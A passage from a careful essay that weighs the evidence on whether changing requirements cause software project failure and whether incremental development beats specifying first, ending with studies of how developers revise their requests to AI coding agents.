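According to InfoQ, Standish held back its 1996 survey while it investigated why the share of failed projects had grown from 31% to 40% in two years. But the average cost overrun fell from 189% to 142% over the same period, and was down to 69% by 1998. Jørgensen and Moløkken doubt that the industry improved so quickly, and suggest that later samples may have contained fewer failure stories.

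Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects and argued that the definitions measure how well people estimate, not whether the software was worth having. The definitions also count errors in one direction only. A project that uses half its budget counts as a success, however bad the estimate was, so a company can improve its record by asking for too much money. Johnson replied that readers should treat everything in the reports as Standish's opinion.

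He had already conceded part of this in the interview with Hartmann, where he said that a project can miss all three targets and still be a success. Standish later changed its definition as well. In the figures Dominguez lists for 2011 to 2015, a project counts as successful if it was on time and on budget with a satisfactory result. By that definition, 29% of projects in 2015 were successful, 52% were challenged and 19% failed. The clinic's project with the two dropped requirements would now count as successful, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of 1995.

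The original figures have also changed meaning as people repeat them. Davis and colleagues cite the 1995 report for the claim that as many as 53% of a project's original requirements change before it ends. The report contains no such figure, and they probably misread its 52.7%, which is the share of challenged projects.

### Fifty-two Australian projects

*A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance* (Zowghi and Nurmuliani, 2002) is better evidence because it compares projects that met their targets with projects that missed them. The researchers wrote to 430 Australian companies, and 92 replied. Of those, 40 did not develop software in-house, and the other 52 each described one project from the previous two years. Zowghi and Nurmuliani report a response rate of 21%, but only 12% of the companies gave usable answers.

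Respondents said whether the project had finished on time and on budget. They also rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with eight statements about its requirements. Three statements did not fit the rest statistically, so the researchers dropped them and combined the other five into a volatility score.

Only two of the five statements behind this score are about change: that requirements fluctuated in the later stages, and that the final requirements differed from the first ones. The other three are about disagreement, for example that stakeholders found it difficult to agree among themselves. If the clinic's doctors and receptionists argued over the specification for three months and then never changed it, the project could still get a fairly high score, and the argument would probably make it late.

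The score had a correlation of −0.41 with finishing on time and, for the 46 projects with an answer, −0.31 with finishing on budget. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which is about 17% for time and 10% for budget. Other factors therefore accounted for most of the variation in whether projects finished on time.

Still, 17% is enough to matter to a client. In a model the researchers fitted, raising a project's score from zero, which should be roughly the average, to one lowers its predicted chance of finishing on time from about 60% to 35%, and of finishing on budget from about 55% to 38%.

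All these numbers are very imprecise because there were so few projects. By the usual approximation, the true correlation with finishing on time could be anywhere from −0.15 to −0.61, which would account for between 2% and 38% of the variation. For budget, the range is −0.02 to −0.55, which barely excludes zero.

Selective memory could also make the correlation look stronger than it is. The researchers expected people to answer from memory instead of checking project archives, and the same person supplied both the volatility ratings and the outcome. A manager whose project finished six months late has a reason to remember that the users kept changing their minds, while one who finished on time may have forgotten just as many changes. In Loconsole and Börstler's case study, people's impressions of volatility did not match the recorded changes, which suggests that this is a real danger.

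Zowghi and Nurmuliani also asked how much requirements had changed at each stage. Most respondents rated change as high during requirements analysis, and the ratings fluctuated again at the end of prototyping. The researchers attribute this fluctuation to users changing their minds after seeing early prototypes. That explanation fits IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"), but respondents rated how much requirements changed at that stage, not why. The researchers regard change as constructive until someone has signed the specification, and think only later change may do damage.

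### Interviews and simulations

Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems*, interviewed people working on 17 large projects at nine companies. The three recurring problems were that few people on a project knew much about the field the software was for, requirements fluctuated and conflicted, and communication and coordination broke down.

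These problems can make each other worse. Changing the clinic's appointments from ten minutes to fifteen may take little work. But if the programmer of the calendar hears about the change and the programmer of the doctors' daily list does not, the two parts won't match, and someone will have to find out why. A change that is harmless on a team of three could therefore cause a lot of extra work on a team of three hundred. The interviews are good evidence that experienced people regarded fluctuating requirements as a serious difficulty, but they can't show how many projects would have gone well with stable requirements.

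*Understanding the effects of requirements volatility in software engineering* (Ferreira, Collofello and colleagues, 2009) uses a simulation to estimate the size of the effect. *When Does Requirements Volatility Stop All Forward Progress?* (Lane and Boehm, 2007) summarises an earlier account of the model, which used survey data from 232 projects. More than 78% of respondents had experienced some volatility, and volatility had increased the size of the software by 32% on average. In the model, once design has begun, later changes do more harm. Changes also lower morale, so people work more slowly and make more mistakes.

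The survey figures are useful, although they too depend on what respondents reported. The simulation cannot test whether change causes trouble, because its builders assumed that it does. *Impact of Software Requirement Volatility Pattern on Project Dynamics* (2011) has the same limit. It fed different patterns of change into a model of a waterfall project and found that the results departed from the estimates. Such models help a manager work out how much delay to expect if their assumptions are right.

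### Other explanations for the link

Projects whose requirements change a lot may do worse even if the changes do little harm. One reason is that long projects give requirements more time to change, and long projects are usually large. Large projects run into trouble for many reasons, such as staff leaving or parts not fitting together. Johnson and Mulder call size the single most important factor in how projects turn out, though their evidence comes from the same private database.

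Zowghi and Nurmuliani tried to allow for this by adding project size and organisation size to their model, and found no significant effect of either. But their projects ranged from 1 to 3,000 person-months, and a sample of 52 could easily miss an effect of size.

Trouble in a project can also cause its requirements to change. If the clinic's supplier falls behind because a programmer is ill, the manager may postpone the waiting-list feature to save the delivery date. A researcher who studies the project later will find both trouble and changed requirements, although the trouble came first. Such cuts are common in the Standish data, where challenged projects delivered on average only 61% of the features originally specified. They were rare in the Australian release that Nurmuliani and colleagues studied, where only one request in 37 reduced the scope.

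A third possibility is that something else causes both the changes and the failure. *Characterizing the impact of requirements volatility* surveyed experts in five workshops, and their answers pointed to poor initial understanding of the system and the customer's needs as the leading cause of volatility. A team that understands the job poorly will also estimate it badly, so it will probably be late whether or not it changes the requirements. Forbidding changes would not help that team, because it would still be building the wrong thing.

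The evidence on user involvement suggests that more change does not always make a project more likely to fail. Executives surveyed by Standish put lack of user involvement at or near the top of their list of problems, but Zowghi and Nurmuliani found that projects with more user representatives had more volatile requirements. If both findings are right, involving more users brings more change and also helps projects succeed. Frequent communication between users and developers, however, went with less volatility. Perhaps more users raise more conflicting wishes, and more conversation settles them sooner.

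Davis and colleagues cite Yourdon and Young, who report that projects went over budget or ran late whenever changes exceeded 0.5% to 1% a month. Most large projects probably exceed that rate, so it is of little use as a threshold for telling healthy projects from troubled ones.

A better test would compare projects of similar size, count their changes as they happened, and check whether the delays came before or after the changes. Zowghi and Nurmuliani left it to later work to verify causal relationships, and in 2007 Nurmuliani still described the consequences of volatility as poorly understood. It is safe to say that late changes add work and that projects which don't budget for that work overrun. There is only weak evidence that change is a leading cause of failure, meaning that the same projects would have succeeded without it.

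### The cost of refusing a change

Davis and colleagues accept that projects with more requirements change tend to cost more, take longer and contain more defects, but they disagree that managers should therefore prevent such change. They point out that anyone who wanted only to minimise the cost of development could do so by having almost no requirements.

They propose looking at the cost of satisfying the customer's needs instead. In their notation, R is the original set of requirements, N the original needs, and ΔR and ΔN the changes to each. The cost of development depends on R and ΔR. The cost of satisfying the customer depends on these and on the gaps between R and N and between ΔR and ΔN. Refusing changes reduces ΔR, which makes development cheaper. But the project has no control over ΔN, so the gap between ΔR and ΔN grows.

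If the clinic's manager refuses to change the specification when the health ministry orders clinics to let parents book for their children, the supplier will finish on time and on budget. But parents won't be able to book, and the clinic will have to pay for a second project to comply with the order. Davis and colleagues describe this as exchanging project risk (missing the budget or deadline) for product risk (delivering something that doesn't meet the need).

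They apply the same reasoning to changes nobody needs, such as the manager's animated logo. Changing the requirements while needs stay the same also widens the gap between them, and the project has to pay for the work. A high rate of change is therefore reasonable when needs are changing fast but wasteful when they are stable.

A project manager at an insurance company told the Standish Group that his team of thirty had delivered an application two years late, for a product the company had stopped selling more than a year earlier. The need had changed and the team had not noticed. The most valuable change request would have been one to cancel the project. Needs that had disappeared made up 7.5% of the reasons given for cancelled projects, close to the 8.7% for changing requirements.

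The paper by Davis and colleagues presents an argument but no new data, and its graphs have no scales on their axes. It shows that suppressing change does harm that studies of budgets and deadlines leave out. Davis and colleagues also claim that this harm is as large as the harm done by making the changes, but they do not show this.

They also go too far in saying that the gap between changing requirements and changing needs should be as small as possible, regardless of development cost. Some needs are not worth meeting in software, such as the rare exception in the University of Waterloo's registration system that an administrator handles by hand.

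A manager can also accept a change and schedule it for later. According to Lane and Boehm, whether volatility stops all forward progress depends on how the changes arrive. Continual change probably stops it, at least on projects with high rates of change. A few controlled bursts might stop it, but not for long. Deferring changes to the next increment, or version, probably doesn't stop it. Deferral disrupts people's work less, but leaves the need unmet for a few weeks or months. The clinic's column of languages can wait that long, but a ministry order that takes effect next week can't.

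### The Virtual Case File

The FBI's Virtual Case File is one of the best-documented software failures, and its requirements changed drastically. In June 2001 the bureau hired a contractor, SAIC, to give its old investigative software a web interface, as part of a modernisation programme called Trilogy. After the attacks of 11 September, the bureau decided this would not be enough and asked SAIC to build a completely new case management system. It also wanted the programme to move faster. SAIC delivered a version in December 2003, which the FBI rejected. The bureau abandoned the system in 2005, after spending about $170 million on it.

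In *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Project* (2005), the Justice Department's inspector general lists poorly defined and slowly evolving requirements among the causes of the project's problems. The audit also lists unrealistic schedules, weak contracts, poor oversight and the lack of an enterprise architecture (a plan of how an organisation's systems fit together). The contracts set no firm milestones and no penalties for missing them. Fifteen people held key IT management posts on Trilogy in about three years, five of them as permanent or acting chief information officer.

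Several of these problems would have been dangerous even if the requirements had never changed. The National Research Council, which reviewed Trilogy in 2004, warned against the FBI's plan to move everyone from the old system to the new one all at once. If the new system had failed, agents would have had nothing to fall back on.

The FBI and SAIC disagreed about the faults in the delivered version, much like the clients and vendors in Jones's lawsuits. *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?* (Goldstein, 2005) reports that an arbitrator examined 59 disputed issues and found that 19 were changes the FBI had made to the requirements and 40 were SAIC's errors. These are only counts, and some of SAIC's errors may have happened because the requirements kept changing.

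The audit's phrase "poorly defined" supports the case for better specifications, but the largest single change came from outside, and no analyst could have included it in a specification written in June 2001. If the FBI had refused that change, SAIC might have delivered the web interface on time, but the bureau would have had a new front end for software it already considered inadequate. Changing the requirements was reasonable, but it was a mistake to ask for a much larger system sooner, under a contract with no milestones. Boehm advises negotiating a new price and a new date for even a few small additions.

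## Whether incremental projects do better than projects specified first

The FBI waited thirty months for the Virtual Case File and then rejected it. If its agents had been using a small part of the system after six months, the bureau might have found the faults or changed its plans at a much lower cost. This is the usual argument for building in increments, but one failed project can't prove it, because nobody knows how the same project would have gone with smaller deliveries.

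The obvious test is to have two similar teams build the same large system, one incrementally and the other from a specification written first. Kwan and Berry explain in *Specify First or Build First?* why this hardly ever happens. No organisation wants to pay for the same system twice, and one that did would get only a single comparison. Researchers therefore either run experiments on small programs, usually with students, or compare real projects that differ in many ways besides the method. Even the experiments are hard to interpret, because programmers differ so much. In a 1965 experiment on a different question, one programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

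### Seven teams and one program

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt ran the best-known experiment at UCLA in 1982 and published it in 1984. Seven teams of two or three graduate students had ten weeks to write the same program, an interactive version of COCOMO, Boehm's method for estimating software project costs. Four teams wrote a requirements specification, then a design specification, then the program. The other three wrote neither document but had to show a working prototype by the halfway point. The instructors commented on the documents and prototypes as the teams worked, then scored each finished program from 0 to 10 on four qualities.

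Seewaldt later helped to repeat the experiment, and Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995), in *Prototyping and Specifying*, give the original averages:

| | Prototyping teams | Specifying teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |
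| Total score | 18.23 | 18.17 |

The prototyping teams got almost the same total score with 44% fewer hours. They wrote code at about the same speed as the specifying teams (6.3 lines an hour against 5.8), so they saved time by writing less of it. Part of the saving came from producing programs that did less and were more likely to crash or lose data. Kwan and Berry report that a specifying team would readily accept a new feature as "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise it only if there was time. A supplier who has just spent a week getting the clinic's calendar to work will probably be more careful about also promising a waiting list.

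The specifying teams' programs had more coherent designs and were easier to put together from their parts. But most students said they would rather maintain one of the prototyped programs, perhaps because these were shorter.

The equal totals depend on giving all four qualities the same weight. For railway signalling, robustness matters far more than ease of learning, so the specifying teams would have scored higher.

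The teams weren't evenly matched either. Members of the prototyping teams had 53 months of programming experience on average, against 36 for the specifying teams, and more than twice as much experience with Pascal, the language most of them used. The specifying teams were slightly larger, but this explains only part of the difference in hours, since the prototyping teams also worked about a third less per person (139 hours against 212). The instructors who scored the programs had also reviewed the teams' earlier work, so they presumably knew which method each team had used.

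The task suited prototyping. Boehm's book already contained the formulas, so the teams knew what to calculate. They had to work out how people should enter the figures and read the results, and about 70% of the code went into the user interface. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"). The same people commented on the specifying teams' documents and the prototyping teams' running programs, and the prototyping teams' software was easier to use. The experiment provides little evidence about how well either method works when a change comes from outside, such as a new law.

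Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage repeated the task at Aalborg University in 1990 with two teams, totalling five students, who combined specifications and prototypes under Boehm's spiral model. Their programs averaged 28 points out of 40 and scored higher than those of both earlier groups on every quality. But these students had better computers and fewer other courses, helped to design the experiment, and their teams worked an average of 743 hours. Two of the three people who scored the programs were also the students' supervisors. Mathiassen and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the absolute scores.

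Robustness was the weakest score for the prototyped programs in 1982 but the strongest for these. A team can apparently get early reactions to a prototype without ending up with a fragile program, although two teams are very weak evidence.

### Early versions at real companies

Alan MacCormack of Harvard Business School studied companies selling internet software during the browser boom. *Developing Products on Internet Time* describes his interviews with more than 30 project managers between 1996 and 1998. Of the 39 firms that received the survey, 17 supplied data on finished projects, covering 29 products. Because the products were too different to compare directly, a panel of 14 industry observers rated each one against its competitors. *Product-Development Practices That Work*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the panel used a seven-point scale on which 4 meant that a product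 was as good as its rivals.

MacCormack and his co-authors measured how early customers got involved by the share of the final functionality present in the first beta, a working version that outsiders try before the official release. A smaller share meant earlier feedback. IT World Canada gives the example of Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3, whose first beta was about 50% to 70% of the final product and whose second had about 80% of its functions.

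Products that reached customers earlier tended to get higher ratings. Early feedback, the effort spent on architecture, and the developers' experience of earlier product generations together accounted for 54% of the variation in quality. Early releases were not associated with lower productivity, even though the team throws away whatever users dislike.

One strength of this study is that outsiders judged the quality. However, the managers reported afterwards how complete their own product had been at each milestone, and "half complete" can mean many things. The market was also unusual. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, most people in early 1996 would have had no idea what a browser was meant to do, so asking them for requirements would have helped little. The finding may not carry over to a new payroll system for a company that has run payrolls for forty years.

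A later study, *Trade-offs between Productivity and Quality in Selecting Software Development Practices* (MacCormack, Kemerer and colleagues, 2003), covers more ordinary software, with data on 29 projects at Hewlett-Packard. The median project had nine people, lasted 14 months and produced 70,000 new lines of code. On average, the functional specification was 55% complete when coding began, so few projects were pure waterfall. The researchers compared the projects on lines of code per person-day and on the number of defects customers reported in the first year.

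Taken alone, a more complete specification went with higher productivity (a correlation of 0.47) but had almost no correlation with defects (0.04). Teams that had finished more of the product before showing customers a first prototype were less productive, writing less code per day (−0.62), and their customers later reported more defects (0.74).

The researchers then used regression to estimate the contribution of each practice while holding the others constant. Early prototyping was retained in the models for both defects and productivity, but the completeness of the specification was not retained in the productivity model. For a typical project, showing a prototype with 20% of the functions instead of 40% was associated with 27% fewer defects and 46% more code per day. The 46% is calculated from the article's figures of 18.1 and 26.5 lines per day, although the text gives 35%.

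MacCormack and colleagues suggest that a team can learn from an early prototype which features customers want, and that this replaces some of the information a specification would have contained. If they are right, a team can get that information from either a specification or a prototype, and suffers mainly when it has neither.

The statistics are weaker than they look. The published test values imply that the two models used only 20 and 19 projects, after the researchers excluded outliers and presumably projects with missing answers. The researchers also started with a dozen possible explanations and eliminated them step by step, which tends to exaggerate the effects of those that remain. Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, because the UCLA prototyping teams did well by writing fewer of them. A product with a low defect rate may also still not be what customers needed.

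### Recorded overruns in Norway

In *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns*, Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2005) compared sequential projects with "flexible" ones, a group that included incremental, evolutionary and agile development. They interviewed managers about 52 projects at 18 Norwegian companies and took all the estimates and results from company records, which avoided some of the problems of relying on managers' memories.

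Flexible projects exceeded their effort estimates by less than projects specified first. The two groups delivered similar proportions of their planned functionality, which matters because a flexible project can stay within budget by dropping features. They also did not differ in size or estimation method.

The biggest difference was in how managers explained accurate estimates. Managers of flexible projects more often credited good communication with the client, as one would expect, but they also more often credited good requirements specifications. So the flexible projects in this sample still used specifications, and they may have done better because they combined a decent specification with ongoing communication with the client.

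Overruns are still a measure of forecasting, though, which was Eveleens and Verhoef's objection to Standish's definitions.

### Surveys of agile projects

Larger surveys usually ask people whether a project was agile and how well it went. *Does Agile work?* (Serrador and Pinto, 2015) is a quantitative analysis of this kind. A summary by the Association for Project Management, also titled *Does agile work?*, reports the study's conclusion that agile methods have a positive impact on success, and adds that the effect of continuous planning needs more research. The clinic's manager can't use a result about agile methods as a whole to decide whether to insist on fortnightly releases, frequent meetings or a shorter specification.

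The label is also slippery. Jørgensen (2018), in *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, points out that a believer can call a project agile if it works and "not truly agile" if it fails. His own survey asked people at a seminar in Oslo about their last project, and 101 gave usable answers. They rated how agile it had been and how well it had done on benefits to the client, cost and time. Jørgensen counted a project as acceptable if it was at least acceptable on all three:

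| Budget | Agile | Partly agile | Not agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €1 million | 72% of 18 | 60% of 20 | 60% of 10 |
| €1 million to €10 million | 46% of 15 | 40% of 5 | 0% of 6 |
| Over €10 million | 67% of 9 | 60% of 15 | 0% of 3 |

For small projects, the method made little difference. Among medium and large projects, none of the nine non-agile ones was rated acceptable, compared with 13 of the 24 agile ones. If those 13 successes had been distributed at random among the 33 projects, the chance of all of them being agile would have been about 1 in 230, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Several other explanations remain. Jørgensen suggests that more competent clients and suppliers may have chosen agile methods, which would make the methods look better than they are. The result also depends a good deal on who was asked, since people on the client side rated 66% of their projects acceptable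 and people on the supplier side only 46%.

In the medium group, the non-agile projects scored nearly as well as the agile ones on benefits to the client (3.0 against 3.3 on a four-point scale) but much worse on cost control (1.8 against 3.5). Clients apparently got something useful but paid too much for it. The large non-agile projects did worse on benefits as well, at 2.3 against 3.4, but there were only three of them.

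Earlier reviews were less favourable. Dybå and Dingsøyr (2008), in *Empirical studies of agile software development*, searched the literature up to 2005 and classed only 36 of the 1,996 studies they found as empirical. Jørgensen quotes their conclusion that agile methods were not necessarily the best choice for large projects. Mitchell and Seaman (2009), in *A comparison of software cost, duration, and quality for waterfall vs. iterative*, found few studies and no clear trend in cost, duration or quality, though some evidence favoured iterative development.

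### The claim that agile projects fail more often

In June 2024 the Scottish consultancy Engprax reported the opposite result. Its article, *268% Higher Failure Rates for Agile Software Projects, Study Finds*, reported that projects that adopted agile practices were 268% more likely to fail. Junade Ali, who had a new book out on a method called Impact Engineering, conducted the study with the polling firm J.L. Partners. They questioned 600 software engineers in Britain and the United States over five days. Of the engineers, 481 described a successful project and 119 a failed one.

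Engprax counted a project as agile if development started before the requirements were clear, there was no complete specification, and the requirements changed significantly late in the work. It did not ask whether teams called themselves agile. Of the projects that met this definition, 65% failed. The published percentages imply that only about 26 of the 600 respondents were in this group, and that 17 of their projects failed, compared with 102 among the other 574. None of the practices listed in the results is about working in short iterations or showing users a working version.

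The announcement came out on the same day as Ali's book, and Engprax sells software consultancy. Slashdot's *Study Finds 268% Higher Failure Rates For Agile Software Projects* quotes a *Register* report that the research "could be seen as a thinly veiled plug" for the new method. The same complaint appears in Mountain Goat Software's *Agile Mentors Podcast*, though Mountain Goat sells agile training.

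The 10% failure rate for Impact Engineering is partly circular. Engprax defined the method as using all the practices that were associated with success in the survey, then reported that projects in the same survey that used all of them succeeded more often.

Another critique, *The 268% Solution* (2024), published by Scrum.org, rightly objects that the Agile Manifesto does not forbid planning or writing specifications before starting. But it wrongly describes the survey as an experiment in which researchers gave one group of developers a specification and the other only a goal. The writer agrees with Engprax that teams who start without planning fail more often.

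Engprax's results for individual practices are more informative than its headline. It published the share of respondents who reported each practice and the relative increase in success that went with it, from which one can work out approximate success rates:

| Practice | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements clear before development | 84% | 43% |
| Engineers able to raise problems quickly | 86% | 46% |
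| Complete specification or requirements document before development | 84% | 56% |
| No significant late changes to requirements | 84% | 78% |

Projects with clear requirements and written specifications were much more successful, which supports the case for specifying first. But selective memory could exaggerate the differences, as it could in Zowghi and Nurmuliani's survey. For example, the clinic's supplier might have called the 100 requirements perfectly clear if patients had started turning up.

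Late changes made much less difference, even in a survey whose publisher was arguing against agile methods. About 370 of the 600 respondents reported significant late changes. Even if all 119 failed projects were among them, about 250 projects had significant late changes and still succeeded.

### When teams choose their own method

Outside the student experiments, nobody assigned projects to a method at random, and teams have good reasons for the method they choose. Suppose one clinic wants to replace its old booking system with an identical one on newer computers. It can write down what the old system does and have a supplier build that. A second clinic wants software to decide which patients need to see a doctor today. It has never tried this before, so its supplier builds in small steps. If the second project overruns, the cause may be that the task was new, and a fixed specification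 would probably have made the overrun larger.

Across many projects, this can reverse the result. In the following invented figures, building in increments does just as well as specifying first when the requirements are clear, and better when they are not:

| | Specified first | Built in increments |
|---|---|---|
| Clear requirements | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) |
| Unclear requirements | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) |
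| All projects | 70 of 100 succeed | 56 of 100 succeed |

A survey that reported only the bottom row would make it look as if increments cause failure. The bias can also favor incremental projects, as in Jørgensen's example of competent clients who prefer agile methods. Researchers can reduce the bias by recording how clear the requirements are before work begins, but most surveys collect this only afterwards.

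Projects may do better when the method fits them. APM's *Factors associated with the software development agility of successful projects* summarises a study which found that, in successful projects, the degree of agility matched the project and its surroundings. That is a sensible argument against using one method everywhere, but it would be more convincing with evidence that badly matched projects fail.

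### Which part of iterative development helps

Early feedback on a working version has the best support. It was associated with easier-to-use programs at UCLA, better-rated products at the internet companies and fewer defects at Hewlett-Packard. Each of these results has serious weaknesses, but they are different ones. For instance, the UCLA students' experience can't explain the ratings of commercial browsers.

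Dividing the work into small pieces seems to do much less by itself. About three quarters of the Hewlett-Packard projects split development into cycles that each built and tested some of the functions. These projects had somewhat fewer defects (a correlation of −0.42, just short of statistical significance) but were no more productive, and the effect on defects disappeared once the model included early prototypes, design reviews and testing. This makes sense if the benefit comes from what people learn, because a supplier who works in two-week cycles but shows the clinic nothing until the end will not find out about the receptionist's column of languages any sooner.

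MacCormack warned that too much feedback can be a drawback, because different users have different requirements. If the clinic's doctors disagree about how long appointments should be, showing them the calendar every week won't settle the disagreement.

Flexible scope, the freedom to drop or swap features during the work, is harder to assess because none of these studies isolates it. The UCLA prototyping teams used that freedom and saved a lot of work, but they lost points for functionality. In the Norwegian records, flexible projects had smaller overruns without delivering less of what they had planned, so dropping features can't have been the main reason for the smaller overruns. Still, feedback is of little use to a team that isn't allowed to act on it. Jørgensen mentions that fixed-price contracts can make agile work difficult.

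The evidence is weakest for the claim that projects labelled "agile" do better. Jørgensen's respondents and Engprax used the word to mean such different things that their results hardly contradict each other.

### Where specifying first does as well

Specifying first should do as well as working incrementally when somebody already knows the requirements and can state them. Ou's drawing program met this condition, because Berry had used earlier prototypes and knew what he wanted. A larger example in Kwan and Berry's survey is a control system for a country's power plants. A shortage of money twice delayed the start, and the analysts used the time to revise the requirements. After the second version, they realised a project based on the first would have been a disaster. For the third, they assumed they would buy mature software already in use at power plants elsewhere. The project kept to its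 budget but went live almost six months late. Its leader and a member of the supplier's team attributed the delay partly to management. Requirements work took 56% of the total time.

This result favors specifying first, but the analysts were describing a type of system that already existed, and much of what they needed to know had been learned at power plants in other countries.

Parts of a system that users don't see are also good candidates for careful specification. Kwan and Berry describe an information system for British air traffic control with about 200,000 lines of code. Its developers specified most of the components in a mathematical notation and described the user interface informally. After delivery, the mathematically specified components needed 0.12 changes per module, and the user interface needed 0.27. A user interface can be expected to need more changes whatever the method,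 so the gap may reflect the difference between screens and calculations as much as the benefit of precise specification.

Even a very precise specification can contain the wrong requirements. Engineers wrote a mathematical specification for a system that tells British naval crews when a helicopter can safely operate from a ship. They proved that the requirements didn't contradict each other, but the proofs couldn't show that the requirements were what the crews needed. The proofs found 16% of all the faults with little effort. Tests of the complete system found another 21.5%, most of which came from mistakes in the requirements.

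A project can use different methods for different parts. The clinic's supplier could specify in detail how the system calculates reminder times and exchanges data with the national health insurer, and have the receptionists try the calendar in the second week.

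## How users revise their requests when coding agents do the work

With a coding agent, the clinic's receptionists could try a working calendar within minutes, instead of waiting until the second week, and ask for changes straight away. If people discover requirements by looking at working software, they should then discover them all the time. Some developers publish their conversations with agents, so researchers can look for this. But it is hard to tell from a conversation whether somebody has changed her mind or is complaining about a mistake the agent made.

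### How often users object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, with data up to September 2026. A session is one conversation between a developer and an agent, and each turn consists of a message from the developer and everything the agent does in response. The developers had installed Entire.io, an open-source tool that saves these conversations and records which lines of the finished code the agent wrote.

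Baumann and colleagues measured how often developers objected to the agent's work by having a language model read each message together with the conversation before it. They report the results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which accounts for about 69% of the sessions. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns, and in another 4.5% they interrupted the agent while it was working. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

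These figures don't measure how often requirements changed. The researchers divide pushback into corrections, rejections and failure reports, and their "corrections" include changes of mind. New requests, on the other hand, mostly don't count as pushback at all. The messages and labels below come from the instructions they gave the model, but the last column does not:

| What the developer types | Label | Do the requirements change? |
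|---|---|---|
| "you changed the wrong file" | Correction | No |
| "on second thought, skip the tests" | Correction | Yes |
| "undo that" | Rejection | Perhaps |
| "this still doesn't work" | Failure report | No |
| "now add a login page" | No pushback | Yes |
| "change the button color to blue" | No pushback | Yes, unless she had already asked for blue |

The share of turns in which requirements changed may be higher or lower than the 45.7% pushback rate. A clinic manager who asked for ten new features and complained about nothing would have a pushback rate of zero. If she instead had to repeat her request for a 24-hour reminder in every message, her rate would be nearly 100%, even though her requirements never changed.

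The model also makes mistakes. On 100 messages that two people had labelled as well, it chose the right one of the four labels 67% of the time and correctly judged whether a message was pushback at all 79% of the time. The researchers warn against taking the labels at face value.

Counting lines of code avoids this problem. Of all the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit, which is a set of changes that a developer saves to the project. Excluding lines that agents overwrote themselves, 65.4% survived. Developers deleted most of the rest, but we can't tell from the count whether a line was wrong or the developer changed her mind about what she wanted. In the first release of the data, in April, the overall survival rate was 44.3%. Agents may have improved since then, but the collection also more than tripled in size and took in more users of other products.

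### What the first message leaves out

Tang, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied 11,579 sessions by 899 developers who used Cursor or GitHub Copilot, two AI assistants that work inside a code editor. Developers rarely described a complete task at the start. They roughly described what they wanted in the first message, then mostly responded to the assistant's output or to something that had failed. The researchers call this "progressive specification". Developers also asked the assistant to write plans into files they could reuse.

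Only 4,864 of these sessions (42%) contained four or more messages, so much of the refining must have happened in a minority of long conversations or across several short ones.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives some figures on how much developers leave for later messages. The researchers turned 89 recorded sessions into tests for other agents, with a simulated developer in place of the real one. To capture everything the real developer had wanted, they had a language model list the outcomes in each session and the criteria for each outcome. The median session had 5 outcomes and 10 criteria, but in 32 of the 58 sessions used to compare agents, the opening message stated at most two criteria.

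A user who makes a request late may have wanted it from the start. The clinic's manager may already know that she wants a calendar, reminders and a waiting list, but ask for them one at a time because that's easier than writing everything down. This seems to be common. Kim and colleagues recorded 230 conditions for when a developer would raise or drop a request, and 137 of them required only that some other outcome be finished first.

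But 23 of the 58 sessions contained at least one request that the developer made only because of something that came up during the work, such as a failing test. In one session, a developer asked for a small change to make a command print its help text. An automated review of the change suggested adding a hint to explain why the help text had appeared, and the developer asked for the hint if it was a small job. He could hardly have asked for it in his first message, which illustrates Swartout and Balzer's point that an implementation can suggest requirements nobody had thought of.

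### Users who change their minds

To describe how people work with agents, Baumann and colleagues had a language model read each session as a whole and assign the user to one of four types:

- An "expert nitpicker" gives precise technical instructions and corrects details, but keeps the same goal throughout.
- A "vague requester" describes the task in broad terms and leaves most decisions to the agent.
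- A "mind changer" revises the goal itself. One developer wanted to hide a command from users, then decided to remove it entirely.
- "Other" is for sessions that are too short to judge or fit none of these descriptions.

Expert nitpickers were the most common type. Mind changers accounted for about one session in fifteen overall. Their share was 4.6% in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code and 8.0% in the others.

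Kim and colleagues also found that developers seldom gave up a goal because of what they had learned, even though the study included only sessions in which the developer pushed back at least once. When new information led a developer to replace one request with another, the researchers recorded both and gave the old one a condition for dropping it. When she only refined what she wanted from the same outcome, they recorded one request with her final wishes. Of 491 requests, 6 had a condition for dropping them.

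Both methods miss small discoveries, so their results may be weaker evidence than they appear against the idea that people find out what they want by looking at it. Suppose the clinic's receptionist sees three days of appointments at a time and asks for five. This is a textbook case of IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"), but because she still wants a calendar, she would count as a nitpicker in one study and as refining her request in the other. SWE-chat also gives each session only one label, and the model is instructed not to make too much of an isolated incident, so a user who corrected nine details and reversed one requirement would probably be labelled a nitpicker too.

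Session records can also miss larger changes of mind. Entire.io publishes a session only when the developer commits something, so a developer who sees the result, decides the whole feature was a bad idea and discards it leaves no record. Developers may also change their minds between sessions. In the editor study, Tang and colleagues found that developers often opened a new chat to continue the same task.

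The labels are not very reliable. The model's label matched the human label in 69 of the 100 sessions that people also labelled. If those sessions were typical, only about seven were by mind changers, which is too few to tell how accurately the model labels that type.

For the same reason, the gap between 4.6% and 8.0% is weak evidence that people who leave the coding to an agent have firmer goals. A developer who changes direction halfway may also discard the agent's code and write some herself, which would move her session into the other group.

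### Agent errors and second thoughts

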